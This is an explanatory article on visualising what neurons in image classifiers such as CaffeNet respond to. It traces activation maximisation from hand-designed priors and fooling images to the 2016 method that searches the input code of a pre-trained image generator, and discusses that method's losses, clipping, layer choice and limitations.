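# Visualising neurons in image networks with a pre-trained image generator

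## Activation maximisation before learned priors, 2009 to early 2016

Activation maximisation is a technique for studying what a single neuron in a trained neural network responds to. A program keeps the network's weights fixed and searches for an input, usually an image, that makes the neuron's output as large as possible. This neuron is called the target neuron, and its network is called the target network. Activation maximisation is the main technique in feature visualisation, a broader term for any method of making images that show what a neuron responds to.

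An unconstrained search for an image that maximises a neuron's activation tends to end in noise. Since 2016, researchers have often avoided this by searching only among images that a second network, pre-trained to generate images, can produce. The results look far more natural, but it is harder to tell which parts of an image come from the neuron rather than the generator. Both effects are easiest to judge by comparison with the older methods, in which researchers specified by hand what a natural image should look like.

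### Networks, neurons and activations

An image network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's outputs by weights, adds up the products and passes the results on. Much of the early research used AlexNet, a 2012 network with about 60 million trained parameters, or close copies of it such as CaffeNet. These networks take a colour image of 227 by 227 pixels and output a score for each of 1,000 categories, such as "bell pepper" and "gorilla". Their weights come from training on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs.

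The first five layers of AlexNet are convolutional. A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters across its whole input, applying the same calculation at every position. Each filter produces a channel, which is a grid of numbers arranged to match the layout of the image. The fifth layer has 256 channels of 13 by 13 numbers. A neuron is the unit that produces one of these numbers, and its activation is the number it produces for a given image. Researchers often call a whole channel a neuron, since all its units share a filter. In the last three layers, every neuron takes input from the entire previous layer. The final layer contains 1,000 output neurons, one per category, and the softmax function turns their scores into probabilities that add up to one.

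Unlike output neurons, hidden neurons have no labels, and some respond to things the network was not trained to identify. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, built a tool that displays every channel live while a person moves in front of a webcam. Channel 151 of the fifth layer responded to the faces of people, cats and lions, at different sizes and in different light, even though ImageNet has no face category. One way to discover what a hidden neuron responds to is to find a picture that strongly activates it. Neuroscientists have long used a similar approach. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in their survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, trace it to the 1950s, when Hubel and Wiesel showed images to a cat while recording from cells in its visual cortex, and found one that fired for edges at a particular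 angle.

### Why not just collect real photographs?

Hubel and Wiesel picked each neuron's preferred stimuli from the images they had. One can do the same with a network by running a large set of photographs through it and keeping, for example, the nine that activate a neuron most. This is simple, and the results are certain to look natural.

A photograph contains many things at once, so it can be unclear which of them a neuron is responding to. In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) give the example of a neuron that responds to a picture of a lawn mower on grass, where either the mower or the grass could be causing the response. They argue that if an image built from scratch to activate the neuron also contains grass, one can be more confident that the grass matters. This argument is good as long as the grass could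 only have come from optimising the image to activate the neuron. That is no longer obvious when the search relies on a model that has learned from photographs of lawn mowers.

Photographs can also miss part of what a neuron does. In the network that Yosinski and colleagues examined, the nine training images that most activated channel 2 of the fifth layer all showed dog faces. The channel also responded to flowers on a blanket. The synthesised images partly showed this, but none of the nine training images contained flowers. The training photographs may also be unavailable, and the most informative image may not exist in any collection.

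### The search

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, gave activation maximisation its name and its standard form. (Similar searches on small networks are older, as Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, point out.) Write x for an image, as a list of pixel values, and a(x) for the target neuron's activation on it. In its barest form the problem is to find

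x* = argmax a(x),

the image x* at which a(x) is largest. No formula gives the answer for a deep network, so the program climbs towards it by gradient ascent:

x(t+1) = x(t) + ε · ∂a(x(t))/∂x(t).

The search begins with x(0), an image of random pixels. The program runs it through the network and records the activation. It then uses backpropagation to calculate how each pixel affects the activation, which is the derivative in the formula. Training uses the same method to calculate how each weight affects the error. The program changes each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation, with ε setting the step size, and repeats the procedure on the altered image. It stops when the activation reaches a chosen level or after a set number of steps.

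Erhan and colleagues constrained the search by fixing the image's norm, its overall magnitude, and rescaling x to that norm after every step. A first-layer neuron shows why a constraint is needed. Its summed input is w·x + b, where w is the neuron's weights and b is a constant. Without a limit on x, this sum has no maximum, since one can always increase it by turning up the contrast. With the norm fixed at ρ, the sum is largest when x = ρw/‖w‖, which is a picture of the neuron's own weights. Deeper neurons have no such simple formula, but one can still search for an image that maximises their activation.

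Their networks were deep belief nets and stacked autoencoders, which learn from unlabelled images, rather than convolutional classifiers. The training images were tiny, either handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels or 12 by 12 patches of natural photographs. The search mostly arrived at roughly the same pattern from nine different random starts, with nearly the same activation. This surprised the researchers, because a third-layer neuron's activation need not have a single peak. With patches of 20 by 20 pixels, the search no longer settled on one solution, and they suspected that the method had worked only because the images were so simple.

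Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, were by their own account the first to apply the method to convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. They started from a blank image and maximised an output neuron's score minus a penalty on the squared norm of the pixels. They used the raw score rather than the softmax probability, a choice that later researchers had to revisit. The probability of "ostrich" can rise because the scores of the other categories fall, and images made by maximising the probability looked poor. But according to the 2019 survey, an image that maximises the raw score for "hartebeest" is likely to excite "impala" strongly as well, since the two antelopes look alike, and it may then fail to show what is particular to the target neuron.

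### Fooling images

Without any limits on the image, the search usually achieves a high activation but doesn't produce a recognisable picture. For example, the network may classify an image as a bell pepper when it looks like coloured static. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) used the term "fooling images" for pictures in which people see nothing recognisable but which the network assigns to a category with near certainty.

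They produced the fooling images in three ways. Gradient ascent on the softmax probability, starting from the average ImageNet picture plus a little noise, reached 99.99% confidence with mostly unrecognisable images. The other two methods used no gradient. Instead, an evolutionary algorithm mutated images at random and kept whichever scored best in each category. Mutating pixels one by one gave a median confidence of only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, though 45 categories still passed 99%. Mutating small formulas that draw regular patterns raised the median to 88.11% after 5,000 generations. So at least some fooling images are not caused by using the gradient.

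Nguyen and colleagues proposed an explanation that shaped much of the later work. A classifier learns only to divide images into categories, and the region on the "starfish" side of a boundary can be vastly larger than the small part of it that contains photographs of starfish. The search moves deep into that region, and nothing steers it towards the photographs. A second explanation concerns the noise in particular. Yosinski and colleagues found that the five first-layer filters that respond to the coarsest patterns had an average activation of 90, compared with 5.4 for the five that respond to the finest. If later layers compensate with larger weights on the fine filters, the gradient will amplify fine detail on its way back to the pixels. They proposed this tentatively, and it remained a hypothesis.

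Fooling images hold information about the neuron, but in a form that people cannot read. The evolved "starfish" had the blue of water and the orange of the animal, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white. When Nguyen and colleagues gave images evolved on one ImageNet network to another with the same design but different random starting weights, the second network chose the same category about 64% of the time. Patterns that carry over like this must reflect something that both networks learned.

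Another option is to retrain the network with fooling images as a separate class. On ImageNet, this cut the network's median confidence in newly evolved fooling images from 88.1% to 11.7%, but fifteen rounds of retraining did not help a network that recognises digits. Even where it works, retraining doesn't serve visualisation, because it changes the network that the visualisation was meant to explain.

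### Priors made by hand

That leaves the search itself. A prior is whatever makes the search favour some images over others before the neuron has any say. The usual way to add one is to subtract a penalty R(x), which is large for images that look unnatural:

x* = argmax [a(x) − R(x)].

A program can also apply a small correction, such as a slight blur, after each step instead of using an explicit penalty. Yosinski and colleagues preferred this method because it allows corrections that do not correspond to any penalty.

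"Unconstrained" activation maximisation can mean a search with no prior at all, which yields static, or a search over pixels with hand-designed priors but no generative model, which is a much stronger competitor. Almost any method will beat the first, so beating it is little evidence of an image generator's worth. Early researchers also had little faith in searching without a prior as a way of seeing what neurons do. Erhan and colleagues fixed the image's norm, and Simonyan and colleagues penalised it.

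The norm penalty, the oldest of these priors, stops a few pixels with extreme values from dominating the picture, but it does not constrain how neighbouring pixels relate. To do that, Yosinski and colleagues blurred the image every few steps, which removes fine noise before it can build up. Mahendran and Vedaldi got a similar effect with total variation, a penalty on the differences between adjacent pixels. One constant in their formula sets the weight of the activation relative to the priors. When they used the same formula to reconstruct photographs from a layer's activity, a small value of this constant gave more heavily smoothed results. Even with priors this simple, someone has to decide how closely the picture should follow the network rather than the prior.

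Blurred images still have patterns throughout, because nearly every pixel can slightly increase the activation. Yosinski and colleagues therefore zeroed the pixels with the smallest values, or those that contributed least to the activation. They estimated a pixel's contribution by multiplying its value by its derivative and summing over the three colours, which takes far less computation than deleting pixels one at a time. They then tried 300 random combinations of settings and chose four by eye. For the "gorilla" neuron, some of the four gave soft, broad shapes and others gave sparse outlines. They also hand-picked the published examples for clarity, which partly explains why, as they report, one can usually guess the category from a set of them.

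Jitter, which Google's engineers introduced in 2015 in their work on "inceptionism", shifts the image by a random amount before each step. This favours larger structures, which still excite the neuron after being moved, over patterns that excite it only in one exact position. Mahendran and Vedaldi tested jitter on AlexNet's "tree frog" neuron and got larger and crisper shapes. For colour, Wei and colleagues in 2015 pushed small patches of the image towards the statistics of patches from real photographs. Although this prior draws on real photographs, it still counts as hand-designed here because no trained model produces the image.

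All of these act locally. They can make each part of an image look more like part of a photograph, but they don't control how the parts fit together. The typical result in 2015 was several ostrich heads without bodies, or bits of bell pepper scattered across the frame. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, explain that the gradient at each step mixes two kinds of change, strengthening the ostrich that is already there and starting another one somewhere else, and the program cannot separate them. Adding a second ostrich often increases the activation. In the fooling-image experiments, removing some of the repeated elements from evolved pictures lowered the network's confidence in many cases, if only slightly.

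They addressed this with a centre bias. The search first runs with very strong smoothing, which tends to give a single blurry object in the middle, and then sharpens it while giving the central pixels more steps than those at the edges. For the "milk can" neuron, this produced one can, whereas older methods tended to produce scattered pieces. The method does not guarantee a single object, and it assumes that photographs have one thing in the middle. That assumption suits ImageNet but would suit a neuron for crowds or rows of shelves much less well.

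### Facets, and starting from an average photograph

The output neuron for bell peppers has to respond to peppers that are red or green, whole or sliced, alone or in a heap. Nguyen and colleagues call each distinct kind of image that activates a neuron a facet. They suspected that ordinary activation maximisation goes wrong partly because it doesn't specify which facet to draw, so one region of the image develops towards a red pepper and another towards a green one. That would explain some of the odd colours and some of the fragments.

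Erhan and colleagues had found that different random starts tend to lead to the same picture. Nguyen and colleagues instead chose the starting images deliberately. For an output neuron, they took the roughly 1,300 training photographs of its category and recorded the 4,096 activations in the network's second-to-last layer for each one. They compressed each list of activations to 50 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation, and then to two with t-SNE, which places similar items close together on a map. A clustering algorithm divided the map into ten groups. For each group, they averaged the 15 photographs nearest its centre, pixel by pixel, and began activation maximisation from the blurry result. For a hidden neuron, which has no category, they used the 1,000 validation images that activated it most.

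These were the best results that hand-designed priors had given so far. The "grocery store" neuron yielded images of rows of produce, a scene with a cashier, and a shopfront seen from the car park. The "movie theater" neuron yielded seats and a stage, as well as the façade by day and by night. The network labelled two of the grocery-store images "custard apple" and "fig" first, with "grocery store" second. Facets appeared at every layer, with more at the higher layers.

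The number ten was a setting, so the method can show that a neuron has several facets, but not how many. A more serious problem is that the starting image is an average of photographs. If the finished picture shows a green pepper on a cutting board, the colour and the board may already have been in the starting image. Nguyen and colleagues argue that the better structure in these images shows that classifiers store more about whole objects than a few telltale details. They may be right, but the average photograph supplies some of that structure, and the images alone do not show how much. The method also needs a collection of suitable photographs, which gives up an advantage of synthesis.

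### What was still missing

By early 2016 the images were recognisable but did not look like photographs. The mean-image method had eased the problems with colour and facets when photographs were available, and the centre bias had reduced repetition. But each remedy treated only one symptom and added settings to adjust. Looking back in 2019, Nguyen and colleagues still saw a large gap in realism between the best of these images and real ones.

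Yosinski and colleagues also pointed to an ambiguity that tuning cannot remove. Scattered pieces of pepper in an image might mean that the network has learned only the shiny green skin, not the whole vegetable. Or they might be a by-product of changing pixels separately, which makes it easy to add another patch of skin but hard to coordinate a whole object. The group had some evidence for the second explanation, because their images of beetles had coherent structure across more than 100 pixels even with weak priors. They concluded that earlier priors had been too weak, and suggested that a prior learned from data might reveal much more.

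A generative model can learn such a prior. It learns what images are like, whereas a classifier learns which category an image belongs to, and most kinds of generative model can produce new images. Nguyen and colleagues had already written in 2014 that such a model could identify fooling images by their low probability, but they added that the generative models of the time could not handle images as large as ImageNet's.

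The generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks trained against each other, helped to change that. The generator turns a list of numbers into an image, and the discriminator estimates the probability that an image came from the training data rather than the generator. Training adjusts the discriminator to tell real images from generated ones, and the generator to produce images that the discriminator misclassifies as real, so the generated images come to resemble the real ones. With a trained generator, Nguyen and colleagues could search over its input numbers instead of adjusting pixels.

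## The 2016 method: searching the input code of an image generator

The generator used in the 2016 method came from separate research on how much of a photograph can be recovered from a classifier's internal activity. In *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks*, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2016) trained networks to reconstruct a photograph from the activity it causes in one layer of CaffeNet. They released the networks publicly and, in the same year, worked with Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune to use them for activation maximisation.

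*Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) calls its method deep generator network activation maximisation, or DGN-AM. The method searches by adjusting the generator's input numbers, which form a code, and the images it can find depend on what the generator learned to draw.

### Running a classifier backwards

The encoder is the trained network whose internal features the generator learns to turn back into images. Here it is CaffeNet, cut off after a chosen layer, with its weights frozen. The most important layer for DGN-AM turned out to be fc6, the sixth layer and the first of three fully connected ones. Cut off after fc6, the encoder reduces an image of 227 by 227 pixels in three colours (154,587 numbers) to a code of 4,096 numbers, none of them negative because fc6 replaces every negative sum with zero.

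The encoder E turns a photograph x into a code y = E(x). The generator G must turn the code back into an image, so that G(E(x)) is close to x. Training data is plentiful, since every ImageNet photograph supplies a code and the image that the code should produce.

"Close" can mean close in pixels or in features, and two earlier methods each achieved only one. Mahendran and Vedaldi searched over pixels for an image whose features nearly matched the original's, but the images they recovered from fully connected layers looked little like photographs. In 2015, Dosovitskiy and Brox trained a network to predict the pixels directly. It recovered colours and the rough positions of objects, but its images were blurred.

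Dosovitskiy and Brox measured error in pixels and in features on a scale where 100% is the average distance between two different test images, the error expected from picking an image at random. On fc6, Mahendran and Vedaldi's method had an error of 80% in pixels and 19% in features. A generator trained only to match pixels had 46% and 79%. The full 2016 version had 55% and 48%, so it was fairly good on both measures, though Mahendran and Vedaldi's method was better on features and the pixel-trained generator was better on pixels. A feature error of 48% is still large enough that encoding the generator's image again gives a noticeably different code from the one that produced it. The images are more stable than this suggests. When Dosovitskiy and Brox repeatedly encoded and rebuilt an image, it began to change significantly only after four to eight rounds.

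The generator for fc6 has twelve layers. The first three are fully connected, with 4,096 outputs each, and the third layer's outputs form 256 channels, each a 4 by 4 grid. The other nine layers are convolutional, and six of them double the height and width of each grid, taking it from 4 by 4 to 256 by 256. They do this by spacing the grid's numbers out with zeros and then applying filters that fill the gaps. Because the fully connected layers link every number in the code to every part of the first grid, changing one number in the code can alter the whole picture.

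### The three losses

Training adjusts a network's weights to make some measure of error, called a loss, as small as possible. Dosovitskiy and Brox used a weighted sum of three:

L = λ_pix · L_pix + λ_feat · L_feat + λ_adv · L_adv

Each adds up over the training images xᵢ and their codes yᵢ:

- pixel loss: L_pix = Σ ‖G(yᵢ) − xᵢ‖²
- feature loss: L_feat = Σ ‖C(G(yᵢ)) − C(xᵢ)‖²
- adversarial loss: L_adv = −Σ log D(G(yᵢ))

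The feature loss needs a further network, the comparator C, which measures how alike two images are in their features. It is CaffeNet again, frozen, and cut off at pool5. This is the output of the fifth convolutional layer after pooling, a step that keeps only the largest number in each small neighbourhood. The adversarial loss needs a discriminator D, as in a GAN, which learns at the same time as the generator by minimising

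L_discr = −Σ [log D(xᵢ) + log(1 − D(G(yᵢ)))].

The weights were 0.000002 for the pixel loss, 0.01 for the feature loss and 100 for the adversarial loss. The pixel and feature losses add up errors over many positions in the image and the adversarial loss does not, so it needs a large weight to have any effect. The weights therefore do not rank the losses by importance. Training took between 500,000 and a million steps of 64 images each. To prevent the discriminator from overfitting, Dosovitskiy and Brox stopped updating it whenever its loss fell below a tenth of the generator's adversarial loss.

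### What goes wrong without each loss

With the pixel loss alone, reconstructions are blurry. A code of 4,096 numbers does not record the exact position of every fine detail, so the generator minimises squared error by averaging over the positions where each detail might have been. In an earlier version of the paper, Dosovitskiy and Brox illustrate the problem with black and white stripes. If the generator draws the stripes but shifts them by one stripe's width, every pixel is wrong, whereas a plain grey image has half the error.

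Adding the adversarial loss makes the images sharp, but without the feature loss they no longer show the objects in the photograph. Any natural-looking image that roughly matches the blurry image satisfies both remaining losses.

Training the generator with only the pixel and feature losses, without the adversarial loss, produces noisy images. As with fooling images, nothing favours a natural image over the many unnatural ones with almost the same features. Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, retrained the generator for a successor method and also got worse images without the adversarial loss, but theirs were blurrier rather than noisy. Their result is not a strict repeat, because they removed the adversarial loss from a set of four losses, including one on the fc6 features.

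The pixel loss matters least. In the earlier version of their paper, Dosovitskiy and Brox mention that without it, images have flaws at their borders and training is less stable. In the final version, they describe it as helpful for tuning but not strictly necessary.

The choice of comparator also affected the quality of the reconstructions. Besides pool5 of the trained classifier, Dosovitskiy and Brox tried its fc6 layer, a network of the same design trained on unlabelled video, and AlexNet with random weights. All of these preserved the key features of the image, but pool5 gave the best reconstructions. In the successor paper, Nguyen and colleagues also found pool5 better than fc6 or both layers together. They suggest that matching fc6 favours agreement on abstract content over agreement on low-level statistics.

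The discriminator used to train DGN-AM's generator averages each channel over all positions in the image after its five convolutional layers. The average retains how much of each texture or edge is present but mostly discards where it is. Dosovitskiy and Brox did this so that the discriminator would check local statistics. The adversarial loss therefore pushes the generator towards realistic surfaces much more than towards realistic layouts. The generator can still learn where things usually are in photographs, because doing so can lower the pixel and feature losses, which compare whole images position by position.

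### Why it is not quite a generative model

Nguyen and colleagues describe these generators as "close to, but not true, generative models". During training, an ordinary GAN's generator receives codes drawn at random from a known distribution, such as a normal distribution. After training, one can draw a new code from the same distribution and expect a plausible image. During training, Dosovitskiy and Brox's generator received only codes that the encoder had computed from photographs, with no distribution imposed on them and no noise added. So there is no natural way to draw a new code, and the generator doesn't define how probable an image is.

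Dosovitskiy and Brox also built a true generative model in the same paper, a variational autoencoder. Its encoder outputs a mean and a spread for each number in the code. During training, the generator receives a code drawn at random from the distribution these define, and an extra penalty pulls the codes towards a standard normal distribution. Images generated from random codes were sharp and had realistic statistics but lacked global structure. DGN-AM uses the plain inversion networks instead.

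A random list of 4,096 numbers is unlikely to resemble the fc6 activity of any photograph, and the generator's training did not determine what image it should produce from such a list. A search over codes can drift away from the codes that natural images produce, just as a search over pixels can drift away from natural images. Searching over codes makes the fooling-image problem much milder but does not eliminate it.

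The generator tolerates disturbed codes, though. In the successor paper, Nguyen and colleagues examined a generator trained with the same three losses and no added noise. When they added a large amount of noise to its codes, then decoded and re-encoded them, the process appeared to correct much of the disturbance. They thought the adversarial loss might be one cause, since it pushes the generator's output towards typical images and so may lead it to produce similar images from many different codes. This helps a search stay among realistic images, but if the neuron responds to something odd, the generator may replace it with something more usual.

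### The search, step by step

Let a(x) be the target neuron's activation on an image x, as before. DGN-AM looks for the code

ŷ = argmax over y of [a(G(y)) − λ‖y‖], with λ = 0.005.

The target network can be CaffeNet itself, which also serves as the encoder, or a different network altogether. For an output neuron, a is the raw score rather than the softmax probability. The generator's weights and the target network's weights stay fixed throughout, and the search proceeds as follows:

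1. The program starts from a random code.
2. It runs the code through the generator to make an image, and the image through the target network to find the neuron's activation.
3. It uses backpropagation to find the gradient for the pixels, as before, and then continues back through the generator to calculate how each number in the code affects the activation.
4. It changes the code slightly in the direction that raises the activation and subtracts a small amount for the penalty.
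5. It clips the code, which means that it resets any number outside a permitted range to the nearest limit.
6. It returns to step 2, until the activation reaches a chosen level or a set number of steps has passed. The generator's image from the final code is the visualisation.

In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues write step 4 as

y(t+1) = y(t) + ε₁ · ∂a(G(y(t)))/∂y(t) − ε₂ · ∂R(y(t))/∂y(t),

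where R is the penalty and ε₁ and ε₂ are step sizes. Apart from the penalty, this is the rule that Erhan and colleagues used for pixels, with the code in place of the image. The derivative for the code comes from the chain rule:

∂a/∂y = (∂G/∂y)ᵀ · ∂a/∂x.

The last factor, ∂a/∂x, is the pixel gradient that the older methods followed directly. The matrix ∂G/∂y describes how the whole image changes when one number in the code changes. Their product measures how well each change the generator can make matches the pixel changes that would raise the neuron's activation. A step then alters thousands of pixels together. The older methods could easily add a second ostrich head in a corner because each pixel moved alone, but DGN-AM can add one only if some change in the code produces it.

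The random start also removes an ambiguity of the mean-image method, since no photograph enters the search directly. Photographs still influence the result because the generator was trained on them.

### Keeping the code within limits

The penalty and the clipping are both hand-designed priors, now on the code instead of the pixels. Subtracting a penalty on the code's norm keeps pulling its numbers towards zero. In the successor paper, Nguyen and colleagues interpret this as an assumption that codes follow a normal distribution centred on zero. The logarithm of such a density is a constant minus a multiple of ‖y‖², and following its gradient shrinks the code by a fixed fraction at every step, so that the update becomes

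y(t+1) = (1 − λ) · y(t) + a step that raises the neuron's output.

(Strictly, this update is for a penalty on the squared norm. The 2016 formula penalises the norm itself, which pulls the code towards zero with the same strength however large the code is.) A normal distribution centred on zero describes fc6 codes only crudely, partly because it would make each number negative half the time, and real codes have no negative numbers.

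The clipping is based more closely on the codes of real images. Nguyen and colleagues ran ImageNet's validation images through the encoder and recorded the range of values that each number in the code takes. They then kept each number between 0 and 3σ, where σ is that number's standard deviation. The lower limit follows from the encoder's design, and the upper one prevents the search from using values far beyond those that photographs usually produce. They report that clipping substantially improved the images, though they call it a primitive prior.

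Clipping is primitive because it treats each number separately. Two numbers may each be within their limits even if no photograph produces both values together. For example, if one unit in fc6 responds to fur and another to chrome, clipping still allows a code with both at their maximum. Nguyen and colleagues already planned to replace the clipping with a prior learned from data, and the successor method has one.

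### An example with four pixels

The following example is invented, and small enough to work through by hand. Suppose that an image has only four pixels and that the target neuron's weights are (3, −1, 1, 0). Its activation is then

a(x) = 3x₁ − x₂ + x₃.

Brightening pixel 1 or pixel 3 raises the activation, brightening pixel 2 lowers it, and pixel 4 has no effect. The generator takes a code of two numbers, y₁ and y₂, and can only draw

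G(y) = y₁(1, 1, 0, 0) + y₂(0, 0, 1, 1).

Pixels 1 and 2 therefore always have the same brightness, and so do pixels 3 and 4. The generator could have learned this from photographs in which these neighbours always matched.

Substituting the generated image into the neuron's formula gives

a(G(y)) = 3y₁ − y₁ + y₂ = 2y₁ + y₂,

so the gradient for the code is (2, 1). The search raises y₁ twice as fast as y₂. The pixel gradient, (3, −1, 1, 0), contains an instruction to darken pixel 2. In the code gradient this instruction has merged with the stronger one to brighten pixel 1, and only their sum remains.

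To keep the brightness within bounds, let the image's norm be 1 in both searches. (A negative value means darker than average.) The best images are then:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of all images | 0.90 | −0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 3.32 |
| Best that the generator can draw | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 1.58 |

The image that activates the neuron most is a scaled copy of its weights, with an activation of √11, or about 3.32. The best image the generator can produce reaches √2.5, or about 1.58, which is less than half as much. The search still worked correctly, because it found the best image available to it.

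Someone might wrongly conclude from the generated image that every bright pixel raises the neuron's activation. Pixel 2 is as bright as pixel 1, but its brightness lowers the activation by 0.63. It is bright only because the generator cannot brighten pixel 1 without it. Pixel 4 is also brighter than average, although the neuron ignores it. Similarly, the grass around a synthesised lawn mower could be there only because the generator cannot produce the mower without it.

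The generator can also produce the same image for different neurons. A neuron with weights (1, 1, 0.5, 0.5) also has a code gradient of (2, 1), so this generator would produce the same image for it as for the first neuron. But brightening pixel 2 raises the second neuron's activation and lowers the first's, so a search over pixels would immediately distinguish them.

The generated image still correctly shows that the neuron responds more to the first pair of pixels than to the second. If the weights were (0, 1, 3, 0) instead, the code gradient would be (1, 3) and the second pair would be brighter. The neuron determines which image is selected from those the generator can produce.

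Dosovitskiy and Brox's generator has 4,096 numbers to vary, rather than the two in this example, and it is far from linear, so it can produce a great variety of images. It still cannot produce every combination of 154,587 pixel values, and it is used because it excludes most of them.

### Settings chosen by eye

Nguyen and colleagues chose the number of steps, the step size and λ by trying random combinations and keeping the settings that gave the best-looking images. Yosinski and colleagues had chosen their hand-designed priors in much the same way. The justification in both cases is that people will interpret the images, so people should judge them. According to Nguyen and colleagues, there is no rigorous way to measure how interpretable an image is.

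They could not have used the activation as a measure of quality, because they found no correlation between a neuron's activation and how recognisable its image was. They mention this in a single sentence and give no figures, so it is hard to know how thoroughly they checked. If they are right, searching harder for a high activation will not reliably produce a more recognisable image, and a recognisable image may not activate the neuron especially strongly.

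If researchers choose settings by eye to get the most natural pictures, the pictures look natural partly because of that choice, so their naturalness is weak evidence that the neuron itself prefers natural images. In practice, the choice of settings added a preference for images that look good, which is not in the published objective. That objective has only a term for the neuron and a term for the code.

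In the successor paper, Nguyen and colleagues list a small number of steps and a shrinking step size among the original settings that gave high-quality images. Suppose that, in the four-pixel example, the program clips y₁ and y₂ at an upper limit of 1 and doesn't fix the norm. A short search from zero makes the first pair of pixels twice as bright as the second. A long search pushes both numbers to their limit, which makes all four pixels equally bright and hides the fact that one pair matters more. Real networks are not linear, so their codes need not all end at the limits, but stopping early can still shape an image as much as an explicit penalty does.

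### Which layer should the code come from?

Dosovitskiy and Brox's method can invert any layer of the encoder. Nguyen and colleagues compared generators for layers 3, 5, 6 and 7 of CaffeNet, which was also the target network. For each generator, they again tried a random sample of settings and kept the ones that gave the best images.

Codes from the convolutional layers (3 and 5) usually produced fragments repeated across the image, much as searching over pixels did. Codes from the fully connected layers (fc6 and fc7) produced far more coherent objects and scenes. The images from fc6 looked best, and Nguyen and colleagues used that layer in the rest of their experiments.

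This is the reverse of what one would expect from reconstruction, where generators that invert lower layers rebuild photographs more faithfully because those layers keep more detail. In Dosovitskiy and Brox's tests, the pixel error was 43% for layer 5, 55% for layer 6 and 61% for layer 7. But in reconstruction the code comes from a photograph, so its parts already fit together, while activation maximisation has to compose the whole code from scratch.

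Nguyen and colleagues offer two explanations, which could both be true. One is that each number in a convolutional code describes only a small region of the image. The search has to adjust these regions separately, and no number in the code specifies where objects go or how many there are, for example one robin or four. A fully connected layer combines information from the whole image, so its numbers can represent how large objects are, where they are and how many there are, and the search can adjust all the pixels accordingly.

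The other explanation is that convolutional codes are much longer, which makes a good one harder to find. The output of CaffeNet's third layer has 64,896 numbers, compared with 4,096 for fc6. Length seems a weaker explanation for layer 5. Dosovitskiy and Brox inverted that layer after pooling, when it has 9,216 numbers, only a little more than twice as many as fc6, yet its images were full of repeated fragments. The explanation based on small regions covers both convolutional layers, but Nguyen and colleagues did not run an experiment to separate the two explanations.

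Neither explanation accounts for the advantage of fc6 over layer 7, which is also fully connected and has the same number of outputs. The reconstruction errors suggest that layer 7 may do worse because it retains less about the original image, which leaves its generator less information for reconstructing details. If so, fc6 is a compromise, late enough in the network to describe whole scenes but early enough to keep much of their appearance. In the successor paper, Nguyen and colleagues add that fc6 features are fairly general and cover the range of natural images, which would explain why one generator works for many different neurons.

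## What the 2016 method showed about single neurons and pairs of neurons

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) tested DGN-AM on several publicly available image networks, using the same fc6 generator each time. They began with the output neurons of CaffeNet, the easiest target because the generator had learned from its features.

### Output neurons

Nguyen and colleagues compared DGN-AM with older methods by putting its images next to published ones for the same categories. In their 2019 survey, they reprint a version that covers six rivals: the norm penalty, blurring, realistic patches, total variation, the centre bias and the mean-image start. They used the categories for which earlier papers had published images, so they couldn't pick ones that suited their own method. They judged that DGN-AM gave the most natural colours and the most realistic overall structure, but acknowledged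 that this was subjective. They didn't ask independent viewers to rate the images.

Nguyen and colleagues also printed images for 120 output neurons chosen at random, which are a better guide to what the method usually produces. Some neurons, such as "table lamp", gave a single complete object. Many of the dog neurons gave patches of fur instead of a dog on four legs. They attributed this to the training photographs, few of which show the whole animal in a standard pose.

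Some pairs of neurons had nearly identical synthesised images. To find out whether the method was at fault, Nguyen and colleagues compared the images with the four training photographs that most activated each neuron. Where the photographs differed, the synthesised images often differed in the same way. For example, the bullfrog had darker, rougher skin than the tree frog, and the impala had longer horns and a yellower coat than the hartebeest. The Indian and African elephants were almost impossible to tell apart in either set. Maximising the softmax probability instead of the raw score produced different patterns for the two elephants, but the team could not fully interpret these patterns and did not publish them.

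A neuron's image was also a poor guide to how well the network recognises its category. The images for the 15 categories that CaffeNet classified least accurately looked as good as those for the 15 it classified best. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the low scores come from near-duplicate categories, such as "tiger" and "tiger cat", which a network can confuse even when it responds to all the right features.

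They concluded from the complete objects, as they had from their mean-image results, that classifiers learn the overall structure of objects and not only telltale details. This follows only if the structure does not come from the generator, an assumption they defended using networks trained on altered photographs.

### Checking for copied photographs

The generator was trained to reconstruct ImageNet photographs, so a search could in principle find the code for one of those photographs and reproduce it. The resulting image would look realistic and activate the neuron strongly, but it would be no more informative than the photograph.

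To check for memorisation, Nguyen and colleagues took a sample of synthesised images and found the nearest training photograph in the same category for each one. They measured distance in nine ways, using pixels and the activations in each of CaffeNet's eight layers. Pixel distance alone can miss a copy that has shifted slightly, whereas deeper layers respond more to what a picture shows. None of the comparisons gave evidence of memorisation.

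Nguyen and colleagues consider this a harder test than searching the whole training set, presumably because the nearest photograph overall may show something else against a similar background. But the test would miss a copy of a photograph from another category. It also compares whole pictures, so it could miss a background or texture that the generator reused from the training set.

### Hidden neurons

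There was good reason to expect worse results for hidden neurons. The generator had learned to draw full-sized photographs, but a neuron in a low layer responds to a small patch of the image, often with only a corner or a simple texture in it. For hidden neurons in the fully connected layers, every earlier method had produced images that were hard to interpret.

Nguyen and colleagues compared DGN-AM with their own mean-image method on neurons from all eight layers of CaffeNet, showing two images from each method for every neuron. The two methods often led to the same conclusion about what a neuron responds to, but DGN-AM's colours and textures were more realistic overall.

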